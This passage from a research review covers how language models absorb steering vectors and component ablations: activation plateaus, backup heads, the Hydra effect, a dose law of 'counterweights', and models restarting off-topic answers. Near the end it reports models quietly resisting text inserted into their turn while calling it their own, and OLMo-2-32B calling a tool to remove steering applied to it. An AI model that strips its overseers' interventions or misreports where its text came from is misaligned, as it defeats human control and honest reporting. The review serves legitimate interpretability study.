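Plateau experiments measure the total change in a late layer or in the output. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, a study of whether Llama-3.1-8B can report injections, instead followed the injected vector v from layer to layer. They compared the stream with the injection, h', and without it, h:

projection = (h' − h) · v / |v|

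This number measures how much of the disturbance still points along v. It decayed roughly exponentially over the later layers, and the two streams returned to pointing in nearly the same direction.

The streams could have realigned just because both grew longer, but that wouldn't explain the falling projection, which doesn't depend on the length of the stream. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that the added vector persists to the output, so the projection can shrink only if later layers write something that points the other way.

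Even when its projection shrinks, a disturbance may continue to have an effect in other directions. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for different layers and found that steering worked about equally well at each layer. Yet when the change caused by an early vector reached a later layer, it was almost at right angles to the vector trained for that layer. Attention can also carry information about a disturbance to other tokens before the disturbance decays. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2, the logit lens at the last token of the prompt identified the right sentence 72% of the time by layer 20, compared with 20% by chance.

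*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) offers evidence that the content of a representation can recover too. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over many passes and internally represent how far along they are. After the researchers changed this estimate at layer 6, the value read from the activations drifted back, and by the last layers it nearly matched its unsteered value. The most extreme changes left a lasting gap.

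Neighboring layers partly cancel each other's contributions even when nobody has interfered with the model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this in five of seven major families of open models, on nearly all tokens. The average cosine similarity between these contributions is about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means at right angles. If two contributions are equally long, the second removes about a fifth of the first. The amount of cancellation depends on what the previous layer wrote. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers write several candidate features and the next layers remove the unsuitable ones, which might explain why weak steering often fails. Later layers may therefore partly cancel an injected vector, just as they do other content in the stream.

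### Why steering still works

Researchers usually steer along the directions that the model damps least. Contrastive vectors point in such directions, and MELBO searches for them explicitly. So robustness to random noise is weak evidence of robustness to a well-chosen steering vector.

A strong enough vector can also carry an activation into a different stable region. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) mapped where the layers of several models compress the space of activations and where they stretch it. They describe the compressed regions as basins that attract activations, and compare the effect to a dead trout that swims upstream in turbulent water because of the mechanics of its body. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers fell into separate basins along the refusal direction. When the researchers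 pushed only the first token of the model's response into the refusal basin, the later tokens fell into it too, and the model refused to say why the sky is blue. The layers may have held the later tokens there, as in the invented example where a disturbance of 60% grew to 90%, but the model's input also included the refusal it had begun to write.

A second experiment tested whether basins help predict the effects of steering. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English toward Chinese, choosing a separate strength for each activation to move it to the bottom of the neighboring basin. On texts from a different source than the tuning texts, the model's top prediction was Chinese 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the best fixed strength. The gain is small, but they chose the separate strengths from the geometry of the layers alone, without tuning on the model's output.

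## Do later layers make up for a part that has been removed?

Small disturbances can fade on an activation plateau, but ablating a whole attention head or layer is often a much larger change. Models still tend to lose less performance than expected because later components compensate, an effect called self-repair. The term suggests that something in the model detects the damage and responds to it, but the early experiments could not establish this.

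### Backup heads

The first clear case came from GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how the model completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They traced this behavior to 26 heads. Three of these, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. They measured success by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one, and the difference averaged 3.56.

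Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences about unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to supply the name. They gave the name "backup name movers" to the eight heads with the strongest direct influence on the answer after the ablation. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favored the wrong name.

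Two more heads, called negative name movers, attended to the right name and lowered its logit. Wang and colleagues suggested that these heads make the model less confident in its predictions, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. They guessed that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

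### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They named the effect after the Hydra, a monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

Their method compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the amount that the layer's own output adds to a token's logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect of an ablation is the change in that logit when later layers are free to respond. If nothing responds, the logit should fall by the direct effect. If later layers needed the missing output, it should fall further. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the comparison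 into a formula for single heads:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating the head removes that contribution. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the loss.

McGrath and colleagues used a method called resample ablation. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on 15 other prompts in turn, and recorded how the direct effect of every later layer changed. For most layers and prompts, the ablation did less damage than the ablated layer's direct effect implied. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers barely changed. The late MLP layers, which in the intact model reduce the logit of the token the model rates most likely,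 reduced it less after the ablation.

In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The deeper the ablated layer, the more of the response came from MLP layers. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, MLP layers produced almost all of the response, and the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how strongly later layers compensated.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate these responses. An early component produces x, which normally equals the input u, and the output is y = x + f. One possibility, which they call erasure, is

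f = −x

so that y is zero whatever happens to x. The other is self-repair in a strict sense:

f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

so that y always equals u. In both cases, setting x to zero leaves the output unchanged. But only strict self-repair requires the network to check whether x has the value it should have.

The results show that dropout is not necessary for later layers to compensate. They don't explain why models develop this robustness, which looks like a waste of parameters because this kind of damage never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that can work without them.

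### When the opposition loses its target

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained one of the negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 77% of the head's effect on ordinary web text, and it improves the model's predictions by reducing its tendency to copy.

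Suppression by head 10.7 also produces self-repair. If a researcher ablates the heads that predict a name (the name movers), head 10.7 has less to suppress, so it lowers the name's logit less. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in all the heads after the name movers and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

The backup heads had no large negative effect in the intact model, and they began to support the right name after the ablation. McDougall and colleagues therefore concluded that these heads work by a different mechanism.

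### Partial and noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text instead of specially chosen tasks. They ablated one attention head at a time in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, using a million tokens for many of the models, and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average. It also varied widely between tokens for the same head, and sometimes the ablation even raised the logit of the right token. They doubted that a single mechanism could explain these results.

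One of the mechanisms they found is the final normalization step, called LayerNorm in many models. It divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor after ablation, S', is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no other component responds,

change in the logit = (S/S' − 1) × logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect

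Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S' is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, rather than by −0.5. The difference of 0.19 counts as self-repair, although no other head or neuron has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda tested this with a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the normalization step comes afterward. S/S' was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% when they replaced the head's output with its average, and 100% when they replaced it with zeros. Across models, normalization made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. That figure is rough because they had to limit each token's share to between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values from distorting the average.

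The other mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds 2 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7 times as much, or 1.4, leaving a net contribution of 0.6. Ablating the early component removes both terms, so the logit falls by only 0.6 even though the direct effect was 2. The formula gives a self-repair of 1.4, although the neuron has merely stopped subtracting.

This compensation happens in a small set of neurons, though not always the same ones. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, some in one direction and some in the other, and most of these changes cancelled out.

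Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repair themselves on purpose. The normalization result led them to warn that more of what looks like self-repair could be a side effect of the unnatural states that ablation creates.

### Ablation as a dose

Removing a component completely can't show whether a later component was already opposing it or switched on in response to the loss. Suppose that an early component A normally writes 2. A later component might subtract 0.7 times whatever A writes, or it might add 1.4 once A falls below 0.5:

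| A writes | Standing opposition adds | Emergency switch adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (intact) | −1.4 | 0 |
| 1 (half removed) | −0.7 | 0 |
| 0 (fully removed) | 0 | 1.4 |

In both cases, the later component's contribution rises by 1.4 when A falls from 2 to 0. Removing only part of A distinguishes the two cases, as does the later component's behavior in the intact model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, removed signals gradually. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured the margin, the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one. In each model they identified a core of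 one or two neurons that accounted for much of the verdict. Setting these neurons to the values they take on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin.

Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement, a' its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to a value v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a')

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it has the same value for both statements, and at λ = −1 it has the value it would normally have for the partner statement.

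Standard ablations also correspond to values of λ, but the researcher doesn't choose them. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and −1 on the false one, the midpoint is 1, and setting the activation to zero gives λ = 2 × (0 − 1)/4 = −0.5, which partly reverses the signal. If the two activations are 1.2 and 0.8, setting the activation to zero gives λ = −5, far beyond the partner's value. Resample ablation may leave the signal nearly intact if the replacement value comes from another true statement, or reverse it if the value comes from a false one. This variation could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't rerun those experiments.

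The experiment covered 81 directions in layers after the core, of which 54 were single neurons and most of the others were parts of attention heads. The directions were chosen because their output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. A direction's contribution, E(λ), is how far the margin falls when the core is set to dose λ and the direction's activation is replaced with the value it takes on the partner statement at the matching dose. E is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it.

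Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contributions approximately followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" doesn't depend on the core's signal. The slope γ gives the strength and sign of the direction's response to that signal. For 68 of the 81 directions, the slope was reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 16 with positive slopes relays, because they pass the core's signal on, and the 52 with negative slopes counterweights. Of the remaining 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. Because the selection of directions depended on vocabulary, the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere in these models.

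### One neuron, worked through

A neuron in the last layer of the Mistral model promotes the word "false". Its fitted values are own = −0.393 and γ = −0.398, so in the intact model its contribution is

−0.393 + (−0.398 × 1) = −0.791

It reduces the margin in favor of the right answer by about 0.79. Neutralizing the core's signal (λ = 0) shrinks that reduction to 0.393, and reversing the signal (λ = −1) brings the contribution to −0.393 + 0.398 = 0.005, which is almost zero.

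| Dose λ | Predicted by the line | Measured on true statements | Measured on false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.79 | −0.77 | −0.75 |
| −1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| −3 | 0.80 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| −7 | 2.39 | 1.44 | 1.73 |

On the dose scale, the neuron's contribution rises by 0.4 between the intact model and the neutral dose, as part of a trend that begins at the intact model. A researcher who compared only those two points could conclude that the neuron had compensated for the damage. Beyond λ = −1, the response steepens and then levels off, so the line is no longer accurate. Those doses push the core further than any natural input would.

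Some counterweights are much stronger. One neuron in the Gemma model opposes the verdict when the core is intact but supports it at λ = −1, where it restores 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. The corresponding neuron in the Llama model has a much smaller effect.

### How well the law holds up

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the doses 1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical prediction was off by 9% of the direction's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This accuracy required separate "own" terms for true and false statements. With a single term, the lines for Mistral predicted the results at the new doses worse than a flat average would have.

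Adding a quadratic term cut the squared error on the new doses to about a sixth of the linear fit's, although it hardly changed the slopes. The evidence therefore supports a gradual response more firmly than an exactly linear one.

The weights also partly predict the slopes. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes to the residual stream with the weights through which each later direction reads it. The more closely the two aligned, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. Alignment doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays. It also predicts how much a direction matters in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope, so it may reflect the direction's general importance.

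Normalization can't account for these results, because rescaling the stream can enlarge or shrink a contribution but can't change it from opposing to supporting. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the change in the strongest counterweights they checked. Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30% is compatible with this estimate because they deleted a head's normal output, which tends to shorten the stream, whereas Ahmad and colleagues replaced one meaningful value with another.

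Finally, they returned to the name task in GPT-2 small. They varied the signal from two of the name movers and measured ten later heads in the circuit that earlier researchers had mapped. Seven of these, including five backup name movers, followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. The other negative name mover had a curved response, apparently because it receives the signal partly through head 10.7. When they fixed head 10.7 along with the name movers, the response became nearly straight.

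### Does anything detect the damage?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the easing of opposition that existed before the part was removed. This is convincing for neurons like the one in Mistral, which works against the verdict in the intact model and does so less in proportion as the core's signal weakens. The neuron resembles McGrath and colleagues' erasure function, which needs no information about what the signal should have been. The base versions of the four models contain the same counterweights, so instruction tuning did not create them.

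But a neuron with a negative slope γ doesn't always oppose the verdict. Its contribution in the intact model is own + γ, which can still be zero or positive. Another neuron in the Mistral model has own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing when the core is intact and 0.095 toward the right verdict when the signal is neutralized. Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight, but it behaves like a backup. Adding the published values for each direction suggests that about 40 of the 52 counterweights oppose the verdict in the intact model, though several of those in Llama are too close to zero to be sure.

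The same distinction reconciles the results for GPT-2. Ahmad and colleagues found that the backup heads can have negative slopes, and McDougall and colleagues found that these heads do not suppress the right name in the intact model. The findings are compatible because a negative slope shows only that the heads contribute more as the name movers contribute less. "Release of opposition" is therefore a misleading description of these heads, since they oppose the right name very little in the intact model.

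The experiments can't exclude the possibility that a head that is idle in the intact model responds to damage as such. None of the doses were above 1, so a head that starts to contribute as soon as the signal drops below normal would look the same as one that responds to the signal's level in general. A test at λ = 2 could distinguish them, because a head that responds to the level in general should begin to oppose the answer, while one that responds only to a loss should stay idle. The measurements are also averages over hundreds of statement pairs, so a head that switches on abruptly, but at different signal levels for different prompts, could still produce a smooth slope. Ahmad and colleagues allow that some components may become active only under ablation, which they would count as genuine gating.

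### The iterative-inference hypothesis

Rushing and Nanda offer another explanation for backup heads. Under the iterative-inference hypothesis, each layer updates the residual stream in a way that tends to reduce the remaining error in the model's prediction. Several heads in different layers may be able to copy a name. An early head responds to a signal in the stream that a name is needed, copies the name and clears the signal. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal remains, and a later head copies the name instead.

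Some evidence supports this. The backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, so they don't act only after a failure. When Rushing and Nanda gave these heads the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the heads began copying names in the original task too. Some heads also respond to their own output. In GPT-2 medium, adding one head's output back into its input reduced that head's contribution, and adding more reduced it further. This experiment raised a signal above its normal level, but it used a different model and tested a head's response to its own output.

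Self-repair doesn't seem to make up for the removal of heads that attend to the previous token, or of induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. Many tasks also depend on a chain of specific heads in successive layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer improves the same draft of the model's prediction. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some jobs may be too basic or too complex for several heads to share.

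The hypothesis is compatible with the dose law. If later heads do whatever the earlier ones have left undone, their contributions will rise as the earlier signal weakens, which gives a negative slope. GPT-2's weights are also consistent with the hypothesis. The slopes of the ten later heads correlated (0.82) with how well the name movers' output aligned with those heads' own query weights, which help determine where a head attends. The slopes did not correlate with the corresponding measures for key or value weights. The later heads may therefore change where they attend in response to the name movers' output.

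Such heads would be monitoring in a limited sense, because they respond to whether a task is still undone and wouldn't have to detect interference. If an unusual sentence caused the name movers to fail, the backup heads would respond as they do to an ablation, because the same task would be left undone.

It isn't clear how far this extends beyond the tasks in these studies. Ahmad and colleagues tested only true-or-false verdicts that a model gives in a single token, and one small circuit in GPT-2. They searched for counterweights among directions with recognizable vocabulary, so they could have missed a repair mechanism that writes nothing about truth. They also didn't test whether counterweights oppose steering that makes a signal stronger than normal, which the law would predict if it held above λ = 1.

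## Do models steered off topic catch themselves in mid-answer?

Counterweights and backup heads act while the model computes a single token, so a reader could not recognize their effects in the text. A steered model can also recover later, after it has written something wrong. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance (ESR). They measured how often five open-weight models interrupt an off-topic answer and replace it with a better one while the steering continues.

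### Derailing an answer

McKenzie and colleagues ask models 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or calculate compound interest. Without steering, the models answer these well, averaging 88 to 92 points out of 100. To derail an answer, the researchers choose an SAE latent unrelated to the question and add its direction to the residual stream at every token the model generates. They rule out the 100 latents most active in normal answers to that question. Where latents have labels, they also rule out the more abstract half, because models have more trouble recognizing a drift toward something like diplomatic refusal than one toward Hawaiian tourism.

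McKenzie and colleagues search for the steering strength at which first attempts average 30 points for each latent. Few individual answers score close to 30, since most are either largely on topic or completely derailed.

Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, judges the answers. It splits an answer into separate attempts only where the steered model explicitly starts over, for example with "Let me try again." It scores each attempt on how well it answers the question and avoids the steered topic. An answer counts toward the ESR rate if it contains a restart and the last attempt scores higher than the first. Four other models regraded a sample of 1,000 answers, and the judges agreed on whether an answer contained a restart 90% to 96% of the time.

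McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B toward body positions while it answered a probability question. The model began by explaining that the method depends on the position of the body. It told the reader to stand with feet together, lean forward with closed eyes, and count each "ting" or "zap", because the count is supposedly proportional to the probability. It started to give similar instructions for the sitting position, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", said that these methods were not real, and apologized. It then explained how to count possible outcomes. The judge gave the first attempt 0 points and the second 75. The second attempt lost points partly because it contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

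### How often models recover

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its 4,877 steered answers and improved in 3.8%. In approximate counts,

answers with a restart: 361 of 4,877 = 7.4%

answers that improved after a restart: 185 of 4,877 = 3.8%

share of restarts that helped: 185 of 361 = 51%

The other four models were Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and improved in less than 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering, so steering must have caused the restarts in the steered answers.

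The 51% is hard to interpret because any rise in score counts as an improvement. If two unrelated attempts had the same average quality, the second would still score higher about half the time. The ESR rate therefore measures how often a model restarts and then scores higher, and a few of those gains may be luck.

McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether the 70B model stands out because of its size, its architecture or its training. Gemma-2-27B is more than three times the size of Llama-3.1-8B and hardly ever restarts either, so the behavior may be specific to Llama. The choice of layer may matter too. They steered the 70B model at layer 33 of 80 because this gave better results than layer 50, for which its SAE was trained. That is earlier, relative to the model's depth, than in any of the other models, and it left more layers to process the disturbance, which they suggest may help the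 model correct it. Hodgeson (2026) calls the evidence for an effect of scale preliminary in *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, an essay published by AE Studio, the company where most of McKenzie's team work.

Recovery also depends on the steering strength. McKenzie and colleagues tried ten strengths, from far below the calibrated level to far above it. Restarts were most common just below that level, at 2.7% of answers, and succeeded most often, 83% of the time, at a somewhat weaker strength. Strong steering produced repetitive text instead. The peak is lower than 7.4% because this experiment used the same strength for all latents, which was too strong for some and too weak for others. Each strength had only about 226 answers, so 2.7% is about six restarts, and 83% could be five successes out of six. These results support the claim that ESR needs a moderate disturbance, but there were too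 few restarts to identify the best strength precisely.

The effect does not depend on SAE latents. McKenzie and colleagues also built steering vectors from the activations produced by random Wikipedia article titles. With 62 of these vectors, the 70B model improved after a restart in about ten of 278 answers (3.6%, 95% interval 2.0% to 6.5%).

### Prompts, training and ablation

Models restart far more often when the prompt includes a sentence telling them to stop and return to the question whenever they notice they are drifting. With this sentence added, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of answers and improved in 14.8%. On average across the five models, it worked better than a prompt that named the steered topic and asked the model to ignore it. McKenzie and colleagues reason that if a prompt can enhance self-monitoring, the machinery for it must already exist. But the added sentence asks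 for the behavior that the experiment counts, and a model could comply just by rereading what it has written.

Training has a similar effect. McKenzie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the same 38 questions with responses that wander off topic, admit it and start again, such as an explanation of how to add fractions that turns into a history of Roman aqueducts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of these and ordinary answers. Only the text from the admission onward counted in training, so that the model would learn to recover without learning to wander. The model restarted more often when the mixture contained more of these examples. Its ESR rate rose from 0.4% to as much as 18.3%, nearly five times that of the 70B model without this training.

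The share of restarts that succeeded stayed flat, however. McKenzie and colleagues take this as a sign that real self-monitoring may need more than imitation. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that the steering interferes with the second attempt even when the model readily restarts. Either way, a high ESR rate is poor evidence of a special monitoring mechanism, because a few rounds of training on examples can produce a high rate.

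To look for such a mechanism in the 70B model, the researchers paired each question with an unsteered answer to a different question and searched for SAE latents whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. They found 26. Setting all of them to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers and the ESR rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts were about as good as before, averaging 27.4 points instead of 26.3. As a control, the researchers set to zero three random sets of 26 latents that were active about as often and as strongly, and the number of restarts did not fall.

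| Llama-3.3-70B, steered | Restarts | Improves | Share of restarts that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| Prompt to watch for drift | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |
| 26 selected latents ablated | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| Random latents ablated | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |

The prompt and the ablation both change how often the model tries again and leave its chance of success nearly untouched.

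### Reading the derailed text

None of these experiments shows whether the model restarts because of the disturbance in its activations or because of the off-topic text it has written. During peer review, McKenzie and colleagues ran a control to separate these two causes. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had an unsteered model continue them as its own.

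| Condition | Answers | Restarts | Share of restarts that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, 500 characters of derailed text | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, same questions | not reported | 2–3% | about 50% |

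The steered rate is lower here than the 7.4% in the main experiment because McKenzie and colleagues needed long stretches of off-topic writing, which excluded questions where the model had corrected itself early. With the two columns combined, the unsteered model recovered in roughly 7% to 13% of answers and the steered model in 1% to 1.5%.

The prefilled model had no steering vector to detect, yet it restarted more often than the steered model. So the text alone is enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. This contradicts the first version of the paper (February 2026), which said that deviation from expected activation patterns triggers the self-correction.

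The control doesn't rule out that an internal signal contributes to some of the steered restarts. Removing the vector also gives the model clean keys and values for the derailed text, so the comparison can't show whether steering interferes mainly through the current token or through what the model has stored about earlier ones. A direct test of internal detection would steer the model while it processes a sensible answer written in advance, so that any restarts could not be a reaction to bad text, and count how often it interrupts itself.

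The result also suggests that the models may differ only because the 70B model is better at recognizing that an answer has gone wrong, or more likely to acknowledge it. If a small model continues whatever text is already in its answer, it will rarely restart, whether or not anyone is steering it.

### Staying on topic afterward

After restarting its answer, the model has to keep writing about probability while the vector still pushes it toward body positions. The text again helps it stay on topic, because a model that has just written two sensible sentences about probability is likely to write a third, but this is only part of the explanation.

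To find out how much this accounts for, McKenzie and colleagues took 447 cases of ESR and compared the average scores of three kinds of steered text. Answers with no opening supplied scored 8.7. Continuations of an on-topic opening of matched length scored 30.4. The text that the model had written after its own restarts scored 54.5. The on-topic opening therefore reproduces about half of the gain:

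(30.4 − 8.7) / (54.5 − 8.7) = 21.7 / 45.8 = 47%

McKenzie and colleagues conclude in their conference summary that ordinary text continuation can't fully explain why the model stays on topic. The half of the gain that continuation doesn't explain is real in their data, but it doesn't have to come from an internal monitor. Besides an on-topic opening, a restarted answer contains the mistake, the apology and a statement that the earlier methods were wrong. These give the model a strong textual cue to avoid body positions, and the matched opening doesn't include them.

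The comparison also favors the model's own restarts. An answer counts as ESR only if its score went up, so the 54.5 is an average over successes, while the continuations of matched openings include failures. Comparing those continuations with all restarts would probably shrink the gap. Repeating the test with an opening that contains a derailed passage and an apology would show how much of the remaining gap is due to the text.

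### From dedicated circuits to a looser claim

The first version of the paper described the ablation of the 26 latents as "causal evidence for dedicated internal consistency-checking circuits." AE Studio's *Introducing the AE Alignment Podcast* repeated the claim in March 2026, and the project page still has a heading about circuits that drive the behavior. In the final version, McKenzie and colleagues still say the latents are causally involved in restarts, but they do not call them an off-topic-detection circuit. They also changed the latents' name from "off-topic detectors" to "self-correction-associated" latents.

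One reason for the weaker claim is that only about half of the 26 latents are clearly more active when the answer doesn't fit the question. Several of the others are more active when it does fit. The latents' labels also vary widely, and include document formatting, acknowledgments sections in academic writing, hesitation in speech, dismay at mistakes and the need to correct something. Such labels are unreliable, but they raise the possibility that ablating the latents makes it harder for the model to write an apology, not to recognize that one is needed. A judge that counts explicit restarts would record the same drop in either case.

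The result of a test on 20 new questions was harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues split the latents into 18 that are more active on mismatched answers and 8 that are more active on matched ones. If the set worked as a detector, removing the 18 should reduce restarts and removing the 8 should not. But both removals reduced restarts, from 9.6% to 5.4% without the 18 and to 4.6% without the 8. Removing all 26 reduced them to 5.9%, so the effects were not additive. Each condition had about 239 answers, so each percentage is based on 11 to 23 restarts. McKenzie and colleagues say they did not predict the pattern and can't fully interpret it.

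McKenzie and colleagues' measurements over time are also weaker evidence than they seem. In 146 successful recoveries, the latents were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic passage as in answers that had been correct from the start, and their activity began to decline before the model wrote "wait". Other latents associated with backtracking became more active as the restart approached. But the researchers had selected the 26 latents by comparing on-topic and off-topic text, so we should expect them to be more active on off-topic text. Comparing the recoveries with derailed answers that never restart would be more informative. If the latents are just as active in those answers, something else determines whether the model restarts.

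Even at face value, the ablation leaves most of the behavior intact. Hodgeson notes that 73% of the effect remains unexplained.

Compared with the human findings, ESR looks most like the outer loop. The model reacts to derailed text with or without the steering vector, as an outer loop would. The timing also fits an outer loop, because the steered model wrote out instructions for standing and began on sitting before it stopped, whereas Levelt's evidence for an inner loop included speakers who stopped after one consonant. Skilled typists slowed down after their own errors even when the screen hid those errors, but no comparable effect has been found in the ESR experiments.

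### Recovery that the model doesn't announce

The judge counts a recovery only if the model says it is starting over, so it would miss an answer that returned to the question without comment. McKenzie and colleagues tried to capture such cases with a second judge, which rated from 0 to 10 how far an answer moved from off-topic to on-topic text. A person then rated 40 of the answers without seeing the judge's scores, and gave an average of 3.3 to those the judge had scored 8 or higher. The second judge had mistaken other things for recovery, including answers that never left the topic and answers written entirely in another language. McKenzie and colleagues therefore drew no quantitative conclusions from its scores.

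Another kind of silent resistance would raise the steering strength their calibration selects but leave the score unchanged. Suppose a model's later layers cancel half of every vector. The search for the right strength will then select a vector about twice as strong, and first attempts will still average 30 points.

Experiments with fixed steering strengths can detect this. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that contrastive vectors change behavior less in larger models, and suggests that the extra computation in these models may "drown out" the vector. McKenzie and colleagues think this may be consistent with their own results. But the weaker effect could have other causes. The same vector is a smaller disturbance if the larger model's activations have larger norms, and it may also match the concept less well.

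Silent recovery from foreign text is easier to measure, because the experimenter knows exactly what the text says. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured it in newer models, using questions of taste such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept only the questions that a model answered consistently across seven phrasings. They then inserted text into the model's own turn that argued for the option it doesn't normally choose, and recorded whether its final answer departed from the inserted position and whether it recognized the text as foreign when asked afterward.

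When the inserted text was a piece of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned the inserted position in 48.6% of cases. In about half of these (25% of all cases), it still said the text was its own. In another 11% of all cases, it recognized the text as foreign but followed it anyway. Recognizing the text and resisting it also depended on different cues. Rewriting the reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models more likely to recognize it as foreign, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. Whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference affected resistance much more than recognition.

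Wang and colleagues used no steering, so they did not test how models respond to internal disturbances. Their results do show that a model can return to its usual answer after reading text that leads toward a different one, without recognizing that anyone has interfered. When asked simply to continue a conversation with a replaced turn, the models rarely mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. If steered models behave similarly, counting explicit restarts will miss much of their recovery.

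A model can also counteract steering by calling a tool. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), OLMo-2-32B could call one that removed any steering in place. It did so on about 35% of turns when steered toward negative valence (an unpleasant state), 21% when steered that way at half strength, about 7% when steered in random directions, and 4% to 5% when steered toward positive valence. In one transcript, it wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences and called the tool in the same turn.

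The low rate for random directions suggests that the model wasn't responding to steering itself. It may have responded to the unpleasant state, or to the gloomier text that steering in the negative direction tends to produce. Alternatively, that direction may simply make escape-related words and actions more likely, in which case the tool call is an effect of the disturbance rather than a response to it.

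### Newer models and reasoning models

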